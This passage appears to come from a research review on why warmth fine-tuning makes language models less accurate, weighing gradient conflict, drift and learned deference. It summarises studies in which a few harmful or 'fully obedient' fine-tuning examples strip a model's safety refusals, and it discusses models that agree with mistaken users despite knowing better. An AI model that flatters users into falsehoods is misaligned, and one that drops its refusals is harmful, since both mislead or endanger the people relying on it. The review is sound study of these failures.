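The penalty recovered about half of Llama's loss and a sixth of the smaller Qwen's, but the larger Qwen did slightly worse with it. Averaged over six tests outside mathematics, the penalty improved on ordinary SFT by 0.1 to 1.6 points. DFT preserved TruthfulQA scores much better but taught the models less mathematics. These results only modestly support the idea that protecting sharp directions preserves truthfulness. The stand-in may be too crude, or curvature may explain only part of the loss.

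The researchers also measured the slope directly. For Llama, the mathematics updates mostly pointed in a direction that should lower the loss on the other tests, and its average score on them rose from 41.6 to 43.3. For the Qwen models, the signal was weaker and changed sign from layer to layer. The slope was not zero in these released models, so developers cannot assume that a released model is at a minimum for everything it can do. They also cannot assume that any leftover slope will produce a conflict, because for Llama it mostly helped.

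### Where the approximation breaks down

The Taylor expansion approximates the loss near the starting point, and fine-tuning may move the weights too far for it to stay accurate. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual rise in pretraining loss for their 60-million-parameter models. The approximation worked well at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher rates it usually overestimated the rise, and by more for models pretrained on more tokens. The curvature term therefore served as a rough upper limit on forgetting in these experiments.

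Curvature can also change during training. In Kwapong's experiments, the old task's slope and curvature, recorded before training on the new task, predicted slow forgetting well. They predicted fast forgetting less reliably because the weights soon left the region they described, and recording more of the high-curvature directions hardly helped.

The fine-tuning path may bend toward sensitive directions that it avoids at first. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this possibility for safety training. It assumes that the original model is optimal for a skill and that the first fine-tuning gradient almost entirely avoids the directions on which the skill depends, so a test for conflict at the start would detect almost none. If the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then turns the path toward those directions, movement along them grows with the square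 of training time $t$. Damage to the skill grows with the square of that movement, and therefore at least as fast as $t^4$ early in training.

Their experiments did not test the $t^4$ prediction. They compared the weight changes from seven datasets with the directions most important for safe replies. After full fine-tuning, the overlap was mostly larger for the datasets that made models more harmful. With LoRA, the overlap was not clearly related to harm. This matters for the warmth result because the four open models in the Oxford study were trained with LoRA.

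Accurately predicting the loss may not be enough to predict how many answers a model gets wrong. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 99% to 60%, the loss on that question rises by 0.50, but the correct answer is still the most likely one. If it falls from 51% to 49% and a single wrong answer has all the remaining probability, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the wrong answer becomes the most likely one. A small rise in the average factual loss could therefore produce many errors if the model was already close to agreeing with mistaken users.

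## Whether measured gradient conflict predicts lost performance

Premise 4 concerns how the angle between two gradients, the subject of premise 3, affects a model's answers. If the interference hypothesis is right, more conflict between the persona and factual gradients should usually mean a larger loss of accuracy. Researchers have tested similar predictions for other pairs of goals, with mixed results.

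Much of this work concerns negative transfer, in which training a model on one task worsens its performance on another. Researchers usually measure this by comparing the model with one trained on the affected task alone. For example, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not consistently match models trained on just one of them. Gradient conflict is only one proposed cause of negative transfer.

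### When conflict does damage

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argued that gradient conflict is harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply along the update, but that conflict alone is not harmful.

To see why length matters, suppose a model trains on two losses at once, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. A gradient step on their sum changes the second loss by approximately

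$$-\eta\,(\|g_2\|^2 + g_1^\top g_2)$$

If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5, each loss falls by $0.5\eta$, so both tasks improve even though the gradients conflict. If $g_1$ instead has length 10, it dominates the update, and the first loss falls by $95\eta$ while the second rises by $4\eta$.

Curvature makes this worse. With $\eta = 0.01$, the slopes predict that the first loss will fall by 0.95 and the second will rise by 0.04. If each loss has a curvature of 100 along the update, curvature adds about 0.455 to both. The second loss then rises by 0.495, about 12 times as much as its slope predicted. The first falls by only the same amount, so the sum of the two losses does not improve.

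Yu and colleagues measure how similar the lengths are with

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2}$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as they diverge. They prove that removing the conflicting components gives at least as low a joint loss after one step if the cosine is at or below $-\Phi$ and both the curvature and the step size are large enough. For lengths of 10 and 1, $\Phi$ is about 0.2, so a cosine of −0.5 qualifies. For equal lengths, only exactly opposite gradients do.

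They checked these conditions directly on one pair of simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button, over the first 100 iterations of training. Curvature stayed positive and increased. When the gradients conflicted, the condition on angle and length usually held until the model began to learn the second task, then held less often. This fits the diagnosis, but two robot tasks provide little evidence about neural networks in general.

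### What joint training showed

Later studies counted conflicts over whole training runs and compared them with the results. Most used image models that are small by current standards.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, measured the share of task pairs with conflicting gradients. In one experiment, the tasks were to recognize 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. Models with very frequent conflict usually performed poorly, as in early training. Below that level, the share of conflicts did little to predict performance, and it often rose toward the end of training while the loss kept falling.

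That late rise may just mean that training is nearly finished, since the task gradients cancel at a minimum of their joint loss.

The count also depended heavily on training settings. On a set of indoor-scene tasks, changing the learning rate affected the count far more than changing the model's size, even though size clearly affected how well joint training worked. Conflict still had some connection to performance. In a dataset with six styles of picture, quick line drawings conflicted unusually often with the other styles and also stood out in how joint training affected performance.

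Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, varied the amount of conflict more deliberately by training each of three image-classification tasks alongside different sets of other tasks. They measured conflict as the cosine between the target task's gradient and the joint gradient. More conflict went with a sharper loss and with gradients that varied more between examples, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For fish classification, the set of other tasks that conflicted most produced the best accuracy.

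*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) is the closest of these studies to language-model fine-tuning. It fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model from Google, on two collections of language tasks. Joint training raised accuracy from 59% to 68% on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, but lowered it from 80.6% to 79.0% on a larger test of the same skill. In one comparison, models given no task label had slightly less directional conflict late in training than models given one, but scored lower on every task. The paper concludes that conflict, particularly in gradient size, was "rarely predictive of negative transfer" in these settings.

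### From joint training to fine-tuning

These results are a reason not to use the number of gradient conflicts to predict harm, but they come from joint training and don't show that conflict is harmless in persona fine-tuning. When a model trains on both tasks, each task's gradient contributes to the update and can offset damage from the other. Persona fine-tuning usually leaves the factual loss out of the objective, so there is no factual gradient to offset the damage.

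In the earlier example, the two gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5. A joint step lowers both losses by $0.5\eta$, while a step on the warmth loss alone raises the factual loss by $0.5\eta$. The angle is the same in both cases, but the model gets worse at answering questions only when it is trained on the warmth loss alone.

The starting point also differs, because a finished model's factual gradient may be very short. For the same small persona step, factual loss rises less than a tenth as much when the cosine is −0.9 and the factual gradient has length 0.01 as when the cosine is −0.1 and the factual gradient has length 1.

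The 2024 study also measured a different outcome from the one in premise 4, which is about losing an ability the model already had. The study tested how well models handled new examples of a task they were still learning, so its null result is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it first appears.

### Safety gradients

Safety research is closer to the persona case because it concerns how fine-tuning damages a finished language model. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. They compared the gradient from the customers' data with the gradient from a set of safe replies to harmful requests.

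| Harmful share of customer data | Cosine with the safety gradient |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.09 |
| 75% | −0.13 |
| 100% | −0.16 |

Even the last figure corresponds to an angle of only about 99 degrees. But it is unlikely to be due to chance, because two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001. The steady trend also suggests that the harmful examples cause the conflict. So a counterpart of premise 3 seems to hold for harmful data, but there is no sign of one for clean data.

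The cosine poorly predicts the amount of harm, though. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples mixed in. The model gave unsafe replies to 35% of harmful requests when 5% of the data was harmful, 51% when 10% was, and 54% when 25% was. If the cosine changes evenly between the measured points, it would be about 0.01 with 5% harmful data and −0.01 with 10%. Most of the harm therefore appeared while the average gradients were still almost at right angles.

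One likely reason is that a few harmful examples may conflict strongly with safety, but averaging them with clean examples dilutes the measured conflict. The model can still learn from the harmful ones over ten passes through the data. The same could happen with warm replies if rewriting had removed a correction from a few of them.

Yi and colleagues' method, SafeGrad, projects out the part of the customer's gradient that opposes safety. At every step, it also adds a gradient from safe examples that keeps the model's predictions on harmful requests close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Across mixtures with 5% to 25% harmful data, an average of 49.4% of replies were unsafe with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.0% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.7%.

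This result is impressive, but it doesn't establish that gradient conflict caused the harm. At a cosine of −0.05, the projection turns the customer's gradient by only about 3 degrees. Small changes can add up over 1,000 steps, but the added safety training may explain much of the benefit. With 20% harmful data, the full method left 4.4% of replies unsafe, while a version that imitated safe replies without the KL term left 11.7% unsafe, so part of the benefit comes from the KL term.

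A simpler method, which mixed safe examples into the customer's data and used no projection, left 32.7% unsafe. The comparison is uneven because safe examples made up only about a tenth of that method's training data, while SafeGrad uses a separate batch of them at every step. Isolating the effect of conflict would require a version with the separate batches and the KL term but no projection, and the main experiments don't include one.

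### Same replies, different gradients

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared two training sets in which the assistant replies with the same insecure code. In one, the user asks for ordinary code, while in the other, the user explains that the insecure code is for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on the first set made models behave badly in unrelated conversations, but fine-tuning on the second did not.

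In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Giordani found that gradients from the same set tended to align, while those from different sets were often at right angles or opposed. For personas, this suggests that training on the same reply can affect a model differently depending on what the user said before it. A sympathetic answer may produce quite different gradients when the user is correct than when the user is mistaken.

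However, Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them, so the negative cosines may not indicate conflict in the usual sense. If this was the mean over all examples, the subtraction could make nearly identical gradients look opposed. For example, the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, whose cosine is −1. The comparison also covers only one weight matrix in the last layer, and Giordani says it isn't definitive causal proof.

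### Conflict in individual attention heads

A single cosine for a whole model can hide a lot of variation within it. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured conflict separately in each attention head, a component that lets a model draw on information from other tokens. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared the gradient for refusing harmful requests with the gradient for answering MMLU questions.

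They then divided the heads into four equal groups by conflict and fine-tuned one group at a time on 10,000 safety examples, keeping the rest of the model frozen. This is the most direct test here of whether conflict measured beforehand predicts lost ability. The table gives each group's average cosine, converted from the published conflict scores, and its change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

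| Heads trained | Llama: cosine | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: MMLU | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most conflict | −0.26 | −5.8 | −0.14 | −1.9 | −0.22 | −9.8 |
| Second group | −0.04 | −3.9 | −0.02 | −1.4 | −0.02 | −16.3 |
| Third group | +0.10 | −4.3 | +0.04 | −1.8 | +0.10 | −3.1 |
| Least conflict | +0.34 | −6.3 | +0.18 | −0.6 | +0.32 | −0.1 |

In all three models the average over heads is close to zero, even though a quarter of the heads conflict clearly. A whole-model cosine near zero, like the one SafeGrad found for clean data, could therefore result from conflict in some parts of the model and agreement in others.

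Gradient conflict only loosely predicted lost performance. In Qwen and Mistral, the heads with the least conflict did the least damage, but the worst damage in Mistral came from heads whose gradients were almost at right angles. In Llama, the heads whose gradients agreed most lost slightly more accuracy than those whose gradients conflicted most. A small enough safety step on the heads that agreed most should have improved MMLU, so the initial gradients cannot explain the drop. The cause may have been curvature, the benign requests in the training data, or a change in how the model answered multiple-choice questions.

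Cai and colleagues got better predictions by combining conflict with sensitivity, which they estimated by switching off each head and measuring how much the model's accuracy and refusals changed. They correlated both conflict alone and the combined score with the ability lost per point of safety gained. For MMLU, the correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.67 for conflict alone and from 0.94 to 1.00 for the combined score. For the average of four ability tests, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.96 for conflict alone and from 0.73 to 0.95 for the combined score.

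With only four groups per model, a correlation below about 0.95 could plausibly be due to chance, so some of these figures are weak evidence. The combined score also depended on the test used to compute it. When the researchers based it on GSM8K math problems, training the lowest-scoring Llama heads left accuracy on those problems at 63.4%, compared with 83.4% for the next group up. Still, the results broadly support Yu and colleagues' view that conflict matters mainly in combination with something else. Sensitivity to removing a head and curvature are different measures, but both describe how easily changing the weights disrupts an ability.

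Performance can also worsen on some examples when gradients are aligned. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and separated examples on which human annotators agreed from those they disputed. With LoRA, the two groups' gradients had a cosine of about 0.8, but the model got worse at the disputed examples as training went on. With full fine-tuning, the cosine was only about 0.25, and the model learned both groups. The paper suggests that LoRA's rank-4 correction was too small to fit both. These gradients come from a single training run.

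Using LoRA also limits what a gradient cosine can show. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) uses gradient cosines to study models trained on one preference objective after another, but cautions that they cover only the LoRA weights and a fixed batch of examples. The paper calls them a diagnostic rather than causal proof.

### Warmth and facts

No published study appears to have measured the angle between the gradient for warm replies and the gradient for correct answers. Therefore, neither premise 3 nor the link from conflict to errors in premise 4 has been tested directly for warmth.

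The nearest measurement uses activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) rather than gradients. Cheung and Yang estimated one direction in a model's activations for warmth and another for complying with harmful requests. If the two overlap, making a model warmer could also make it more compliant. The overlap was large in the original Llama-3.1-8B but small in the original Mistral and Qwen models, and warmth fine-tuning reduced it in all four models tested. The initial overlap may help explain weaker safety in Llama, but it is a less obvious explanation for the others.

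*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) similarly compared activation directions for helpfulness and honesty. In the attention heads relevant to both, the two directions were about 79 to 84 degrees apart on average, which is close to independent. But helpfulness isn't warmth, and activation directions can't stand in for gradients, because they describe how a model represents two properties, while gradients also depend on the content of the training examples. Even if warmth and accuracy had independent directions, a dataset in which warm replies excused mistakes could still teach a model to be warm and to excuse mistakes.

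The safety results are only an analogy for a similar reason. A harmful training example shows the model complying with a request that the safety data trains it to refuse, so the two datasets train contradictory behavior. Warm rewrites are supposed to keep the facts of the original reply. If they do, their content doesn't contradict correct answers, and they may be more like SafeGrad's clean data than its harmful data. Factual reliability also covers many separate pieces of knowledge, while refusal is a fairly narrow behavior, so conflict might be harder to detect in an average over factual questions.

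Researchers could measure the persona's contribution directly with the no-tone control. Let $g_W$ and $g_N$ be the gradients from warm and original replies to the same conversations, and $g_F$ the factual gradient. Then

$$g_F^\top g_W = g_F^\top g_N + g_F^\top (g_W - g_N)$$

The last term is the part of the conflict that comes from rewriting the replies to be warm. This subtraction works for inner products but not for cosines, because cosines discard the gradients' lengths.

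In the Oxford results for Qwen-32b, warmth training did more harm with sad users than on plain questions, and cold training did almost no harm. If gradient conflict at the start of training explains this pattern, the inner product for warm replies should be more negative with sad users than on plain questions, and the inner product for cold replies should be close to zero or positive in both cases.

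## Forgetting as drift from the original model

Drift is the simplest alternative explanation to gradient conflict for the errors in premise 4. On this account, fine-tuning makes a model less accurate by moving it away from the original, and the persona matters only if learning it moves the model further. Two models that have moved equally far should therefore make about the same number of new errors, even if one was trained to be warm and the other blunt.

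### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or RL, under dozens of settings. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU. The RL models kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while SFT models that had learned the new task equally well forgot much more, especially after training on mathematics.

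The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The KL divergence here puts the original model first, the reverse of the usual order in RL. Measuring it requires no data on the abilities at risk, so a developer could estimate a persona's side effects from the persona prompts alone. In the language models, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$).

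For a cleaner test, the researchers used a small network that recognized handwritten digits and items of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Over hundreds of runs, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of the size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. One such measure weighted each change by the Fisher information for the old task, which approximates the damage from curvature, and it accounted for only 58%.

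In the digit task, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many patterns of answers scored perfectly. Suppose the original network gives an even digit the label 0 30% of the time, the label 4 10% of the time, and an odd label otherwise. Training it to always answer 0 would make it accurate but move it further from the original than necessary. The ideal target keeps the original three-to-one ratio, giving 0 in 75% of cases and 4 in 25%. SFT on these ideal labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network matched that network's results, so the answers the network learned seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

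This is good evidence that drift causes forgetting in a small network. The ideal-target test couldn't be run on a language model because no one can list every acceptable reply.

Drift and gradient conflict may also overlap. In the digit task, the steps that changed the network's answers most also tended to point in the direction that raised the clothing loss. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how a large KL shift on one task disrupts another, and conflicting gradients could be part of the explanation.

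### A weaker correlation in other experiments

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, MMLU questions or arithmetic puzzles. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the example responses. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models.

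| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

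However, KL divergence predicted forgetting only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52. Squaring this gives 0.27, well below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although the 0.71 comes from a more flexible curve. The correlation may be weak partly because it pools tasks with very different KL divergences, which were in the hundreds for arithmetic and mostly below 50 for MMLU. But the relationship also failed within tasks. The published figures for the two smaller models allow six comparisons between SFT on the large Llama's responses and SFT on the model's own. In four of them, the model that drifted further forgot less. RL always produced the least drift and the least forgetting, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between RL and SFT.

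*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) found an even less consistent pattern when teaching models new facts from documents. The four correlations between KL divergence and forgetting were all positive for news-style documents, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative for biomedical documents. Each correlation rests on only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 to rule out chance, and none does. Together, these results suggest that large drift is a warning sign of forgetting, but that the amount of drift doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

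### Training on the model's own replies

Both groups trace RL's advantage to on-policy data, meaning replies that the model itself writes during training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's own correct replies preserved earlier abilities about as well as full RL. They also found that an off-policy method using both good and bad examples caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from RL rarely made much difference to forgetting.

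On-policy training can only make replies more or less likely among those the model already writes. Let $S$ be the set of acceptable replies to a prompt, and $\pi_0(S)$ the probability that the original model gives one of them. Among all models $q$ that always reply acceptably, the closest one keeps the original's relative preferences within $S$, and its distance from the original is

$$\min_q D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(S)$$

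Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the model closest to the original among those that solve the task. SFT doesn't tend toward that model, because it may train on replies that the original would almost never produce.

However, staying close to the original model does not guarantee accuracy. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model that is usually right but makes more errors when it is warm. The last two columns show the models closest to it that always earn the reward.

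| Reply | Original | Rewarded for warmth | Rewarded for warmth and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and correct | 15% | 75% | 100% |
| Warm and wrong | 5% | 25% | 0% |
| Neutral and correct | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral and wrong | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total accuracy | 90% | 75% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.61 | 1.90 |

The more accurate of the two trained models drifted further from the original model. Rewarding warmth alone preserves the original's habits, including any tendency to be less accurate when warm. Qwen-32b may have had this tendency before training, since a warm system prompt alone lowered its accuracy.

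On-policy data must also be regenerated during training. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct replies written by the original model before training still caused severe forgetting. When they generated new replies at the start of each epoch, Qwen models learned as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot little. Having a model rephrase its training data once is therefore not enough. *iSDFT* (2026) classes the rephrased data as off-policy because the text stays fixed while the model changes, and Padmanabhan and colleagues found that such rephrasing did not reliably reduce forgetting.

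RL needs a reward, and a reward for warmth may also reward agreement. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no reward because the model acts as its own teacher. The teacher gets the question and an example reply, while the student gets only the question. The student generates its own reply and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them as the teacher. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained on the examples with SFT, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. For a persona, the example could be a warm, correct reply.

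The evidence on this kind of training is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a similar method, SDPO, balanced learning and forgetting better than RL with GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed. On-policy data alone therefore does not always prevent forgetting.

Developers can also limit drift by replaying pretraining data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting, and that a KL penalty on the data works better than ordinary training on it. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replay with a mild KL penalty reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without making it harder for LoRA models to learn the new task.

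### Tokens that contradict a confident model

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trace the damage from SFT to particular tokens. For each token in an example response, they measure the probability the model gives it and the entropy of the model's prediction at that position, which is low when the model strongly favors one token. If both are low, the model strongly favors a different token from the one in the example. They call this a confident conflict. These conflicts are common in SFT data but rare in text the model writes itself.

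In a pilot experiment, they ignored the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. Their full method, EAFT, reduces the loss gradually instead:

1. Calculate the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens.
2. Divide it by $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, the highest value it can have. This gives a weight $\tilde{H}_t$ between 0 and 1.
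3. Multiply the token's ordinary loss by that weight.

The total loss for a response $y$ is then

$$L = -\sum_t \tilde{H}_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

An invented example shows how this might work on persona data. A user mentions an awful week and asks whether antibiotics will cure their flu. The original reply is "No. Antibiotics won't help, because flu is caused by a virus." The warm rewrite is "Oh, what a rough week! Antibiotics might not help, because flu is caused by a virus." The numbers below are also invented, and each word counts as one token.

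| Word in the rewrite | The model's own prediction | Ordinary loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | "No" 97%, "Oh" 1%, two others 1% each | 4.61 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| rough | Ten words at 10% each, including "rough" | 2.30 | 0.77 | 1.77 |
| might | "won't" 98%, "might" 1%, one other 1% | 4.61 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| virus | "virus" 99%, one other 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In ordinary SFT, the tokens "Oh" and "might" produce the largest gradients. "Oh" mainly changes the tone, while "might" weakens a correct statement. EAFT greatly reduces both gradients because entropy doesn't distinguish tone from content, so it could protect the correction but also slow the learning of the persona.

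Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts do harm because they produce very large gradients. But the difference in gradient size is modest at the model's output, where the gradient is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the probability of the example's token. Its length is about 1.4 for "might", the confident conflict, and 0.95 for "rough". Confident conflicts may do more damage by taking longer to overcome than by producing larger gradients.

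The researchers tested EAFT by training three models on 19,000 solutions to math problems. The table shows the average score on three general benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Model | Original | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1 | 76.5 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 72.7 |

EAFT reduced forgetting in all three models, and their math scores stayed within about a point of ordinary SFT. The KL penalty helped only Qwen3-4B. It lowered the other two models' average math scores, from 66.5 to 53.6 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 40.1 to 36.7 for GLM4-9B. Penalizing drift from the original model therefore doesn't necessarily protect its other abilities, which makes it hard to explain forgetting by drift alone. Forgetting also seems to depend on which tokens the model learns from.

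EAFT also protects a model's confident mistakes, as Diao and colleagues acknowledge. If a released assistant already agrees confidently with mistaken users, EAFT would tend to preserve that behavior.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model that stops giving correct answers may still hold the knowledge behind them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented biographies, so they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. They trained a model on 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

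To check whether the facts had survived, they briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. This retraining could restore the answer format but couldn't supply any facts the model had lost. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies taken at the end of training.

Safety training showed a similar pattern. Ten examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat a new, fully obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%.

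Zheng and colleagues conclude that early training disrupted how the model applied its knowledge to the task. They also infer from a map of the two losses that the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions at the start. If so, gradients can conflict strongly while the facts stay almost intact. A persona gradient could likewise oppose the gradient for correct answers without erasing what the model knows.

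Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied what hides the old facts. They trained a small model on facts about two groups of fictional people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list, such as a different set of cities. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered while the model was training only on the new people, and then slowly declined.

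The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared. Training on the new examples raised the model's internal scores for answers from the second list, and because questions about old and new people have similar wording, it raised those scores on the old questions too. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 3 points higher than every new answer. Adding 4 points to all the new answers makes the model wrong, but subtracting those points brings the correct answer back. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from their trained model, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which came from changes specific to each fact.

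Whether the model recovers old facts depends on the new data. The shift helps the model at first but crowds out the details that distinguish one new fact from another, so training reverses it once the model has learned those details. OLMo 2 1B recovered old facts when the new data paired invented people with random facts, but not when it matched real products with their manufacturers. A product's type hints at its maker, so the shared shift remained useful. Even then, removing the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. OLMo 2 1B was the only pretrained model Palit and colleagues tested, and the two datasets differed in other ways.

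Warm replies probably resemble the product data, because nearly every example trains the model toward the same friendly manner. If that shared shift hides correct answers, longer training on warm replies would not restore them. Researchers could test this by removing the strongest direction from a warm model's weight changes. In the Oxford study's open models, each matrix's rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight such directions. If accuracy returned while the model stayed warm, warmth and the loss of accuracy would be at least partly separable.

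### Warm, cold and unmodified replies

The drift explanation predicts that training on any replies that differ enough from what a model would write will cause damage, whatever their tone. This fits the no-tone results of Shi and colleagues well. ChatGPT wrote the ShareGPT replies, so they were off-policy for the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models even before anyone made the replies warmer. GPT-4o's results in the Oxford study also fit, because it wrote the warm replies it was later trained on and lost the least accuracy on average of the five models. However, its size and training method also differed from those of the other models.

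Another experiment by Shi and colleagues gives this account partial support. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples, drawn mostly from sources that matched their benchmarks. Training on warm replies lowered TruthfulQA scores by at most 2 points, compared with 2 to 9 points after warm training on ShareGPT. This suggests that familiar tasks limit the loss, but the new dataset was also less than a third the size of the ShareGPT set and gave the models practice in the tests' answer formats. Honesty scores on MASK still fell in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. Models trained on the same questions, but with replies whose tone matched the task, scored 7 to 29 points higher on MASK than the warm models, so the content or tone of the replies also mattered.

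The cold control is the hardest result for the drift account to explain. Training on cold replies, which were also rewritten, barely changed Qwen-32b's accuracy and made Llama-70b more accurate. Drift could still explain Qwen-32b's result if the cold replies were much closer to what it already wrote. Researchers could check this by measuring each model's KL divergence from the original on the same prompts. If the warm and cold models had drifted equally far, drift alone could not explain why only the warm one became less accurate. Drift does not explain Llama-70b's improvement in any case, because distance from the original model is no reason to expect higher accuracy.

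Drift also doesn't readily explain why errors depend on the user. The warm Qwen-32b made more errors when the user sounded sad, even though its weights, and so its average drift on its training prompts, were the same. The ability to handle such users may be unusually fragile. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damaged skills that models had gained while being turned into assistants. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B's score on hard math problems fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, near the 27.4% it had before that stage, while its scores on two other reasoning tests fell by less than 2 points. Staying accurate with a sad or mistaken user may also be a skill learned at that stage, but then cold training should have damaged it too, and in Qwen-32b it did not.

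Drift also does not predict which wrong answers a model will give. Ordinary forgetting gives no reason to expect a model to favor a falsehood that the user has just stated, but the gap in errors between the warm and original models widened when users stated one. Forgetting also cannot explain the errors that a warm system prompt alone caused in Qwen-32b.

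## Models that know the answer and agree anyway

Learned deference is the other main alternative explanation to gradient conflict under premise 4, and it would directly explain why a warm model repeats a falsehood the user has just stated. On this account, models learn before persona training that friendly speakers avoid contradicting people, and persona fine-tuning strengthens that habit while leaving the model's knowledge intact.

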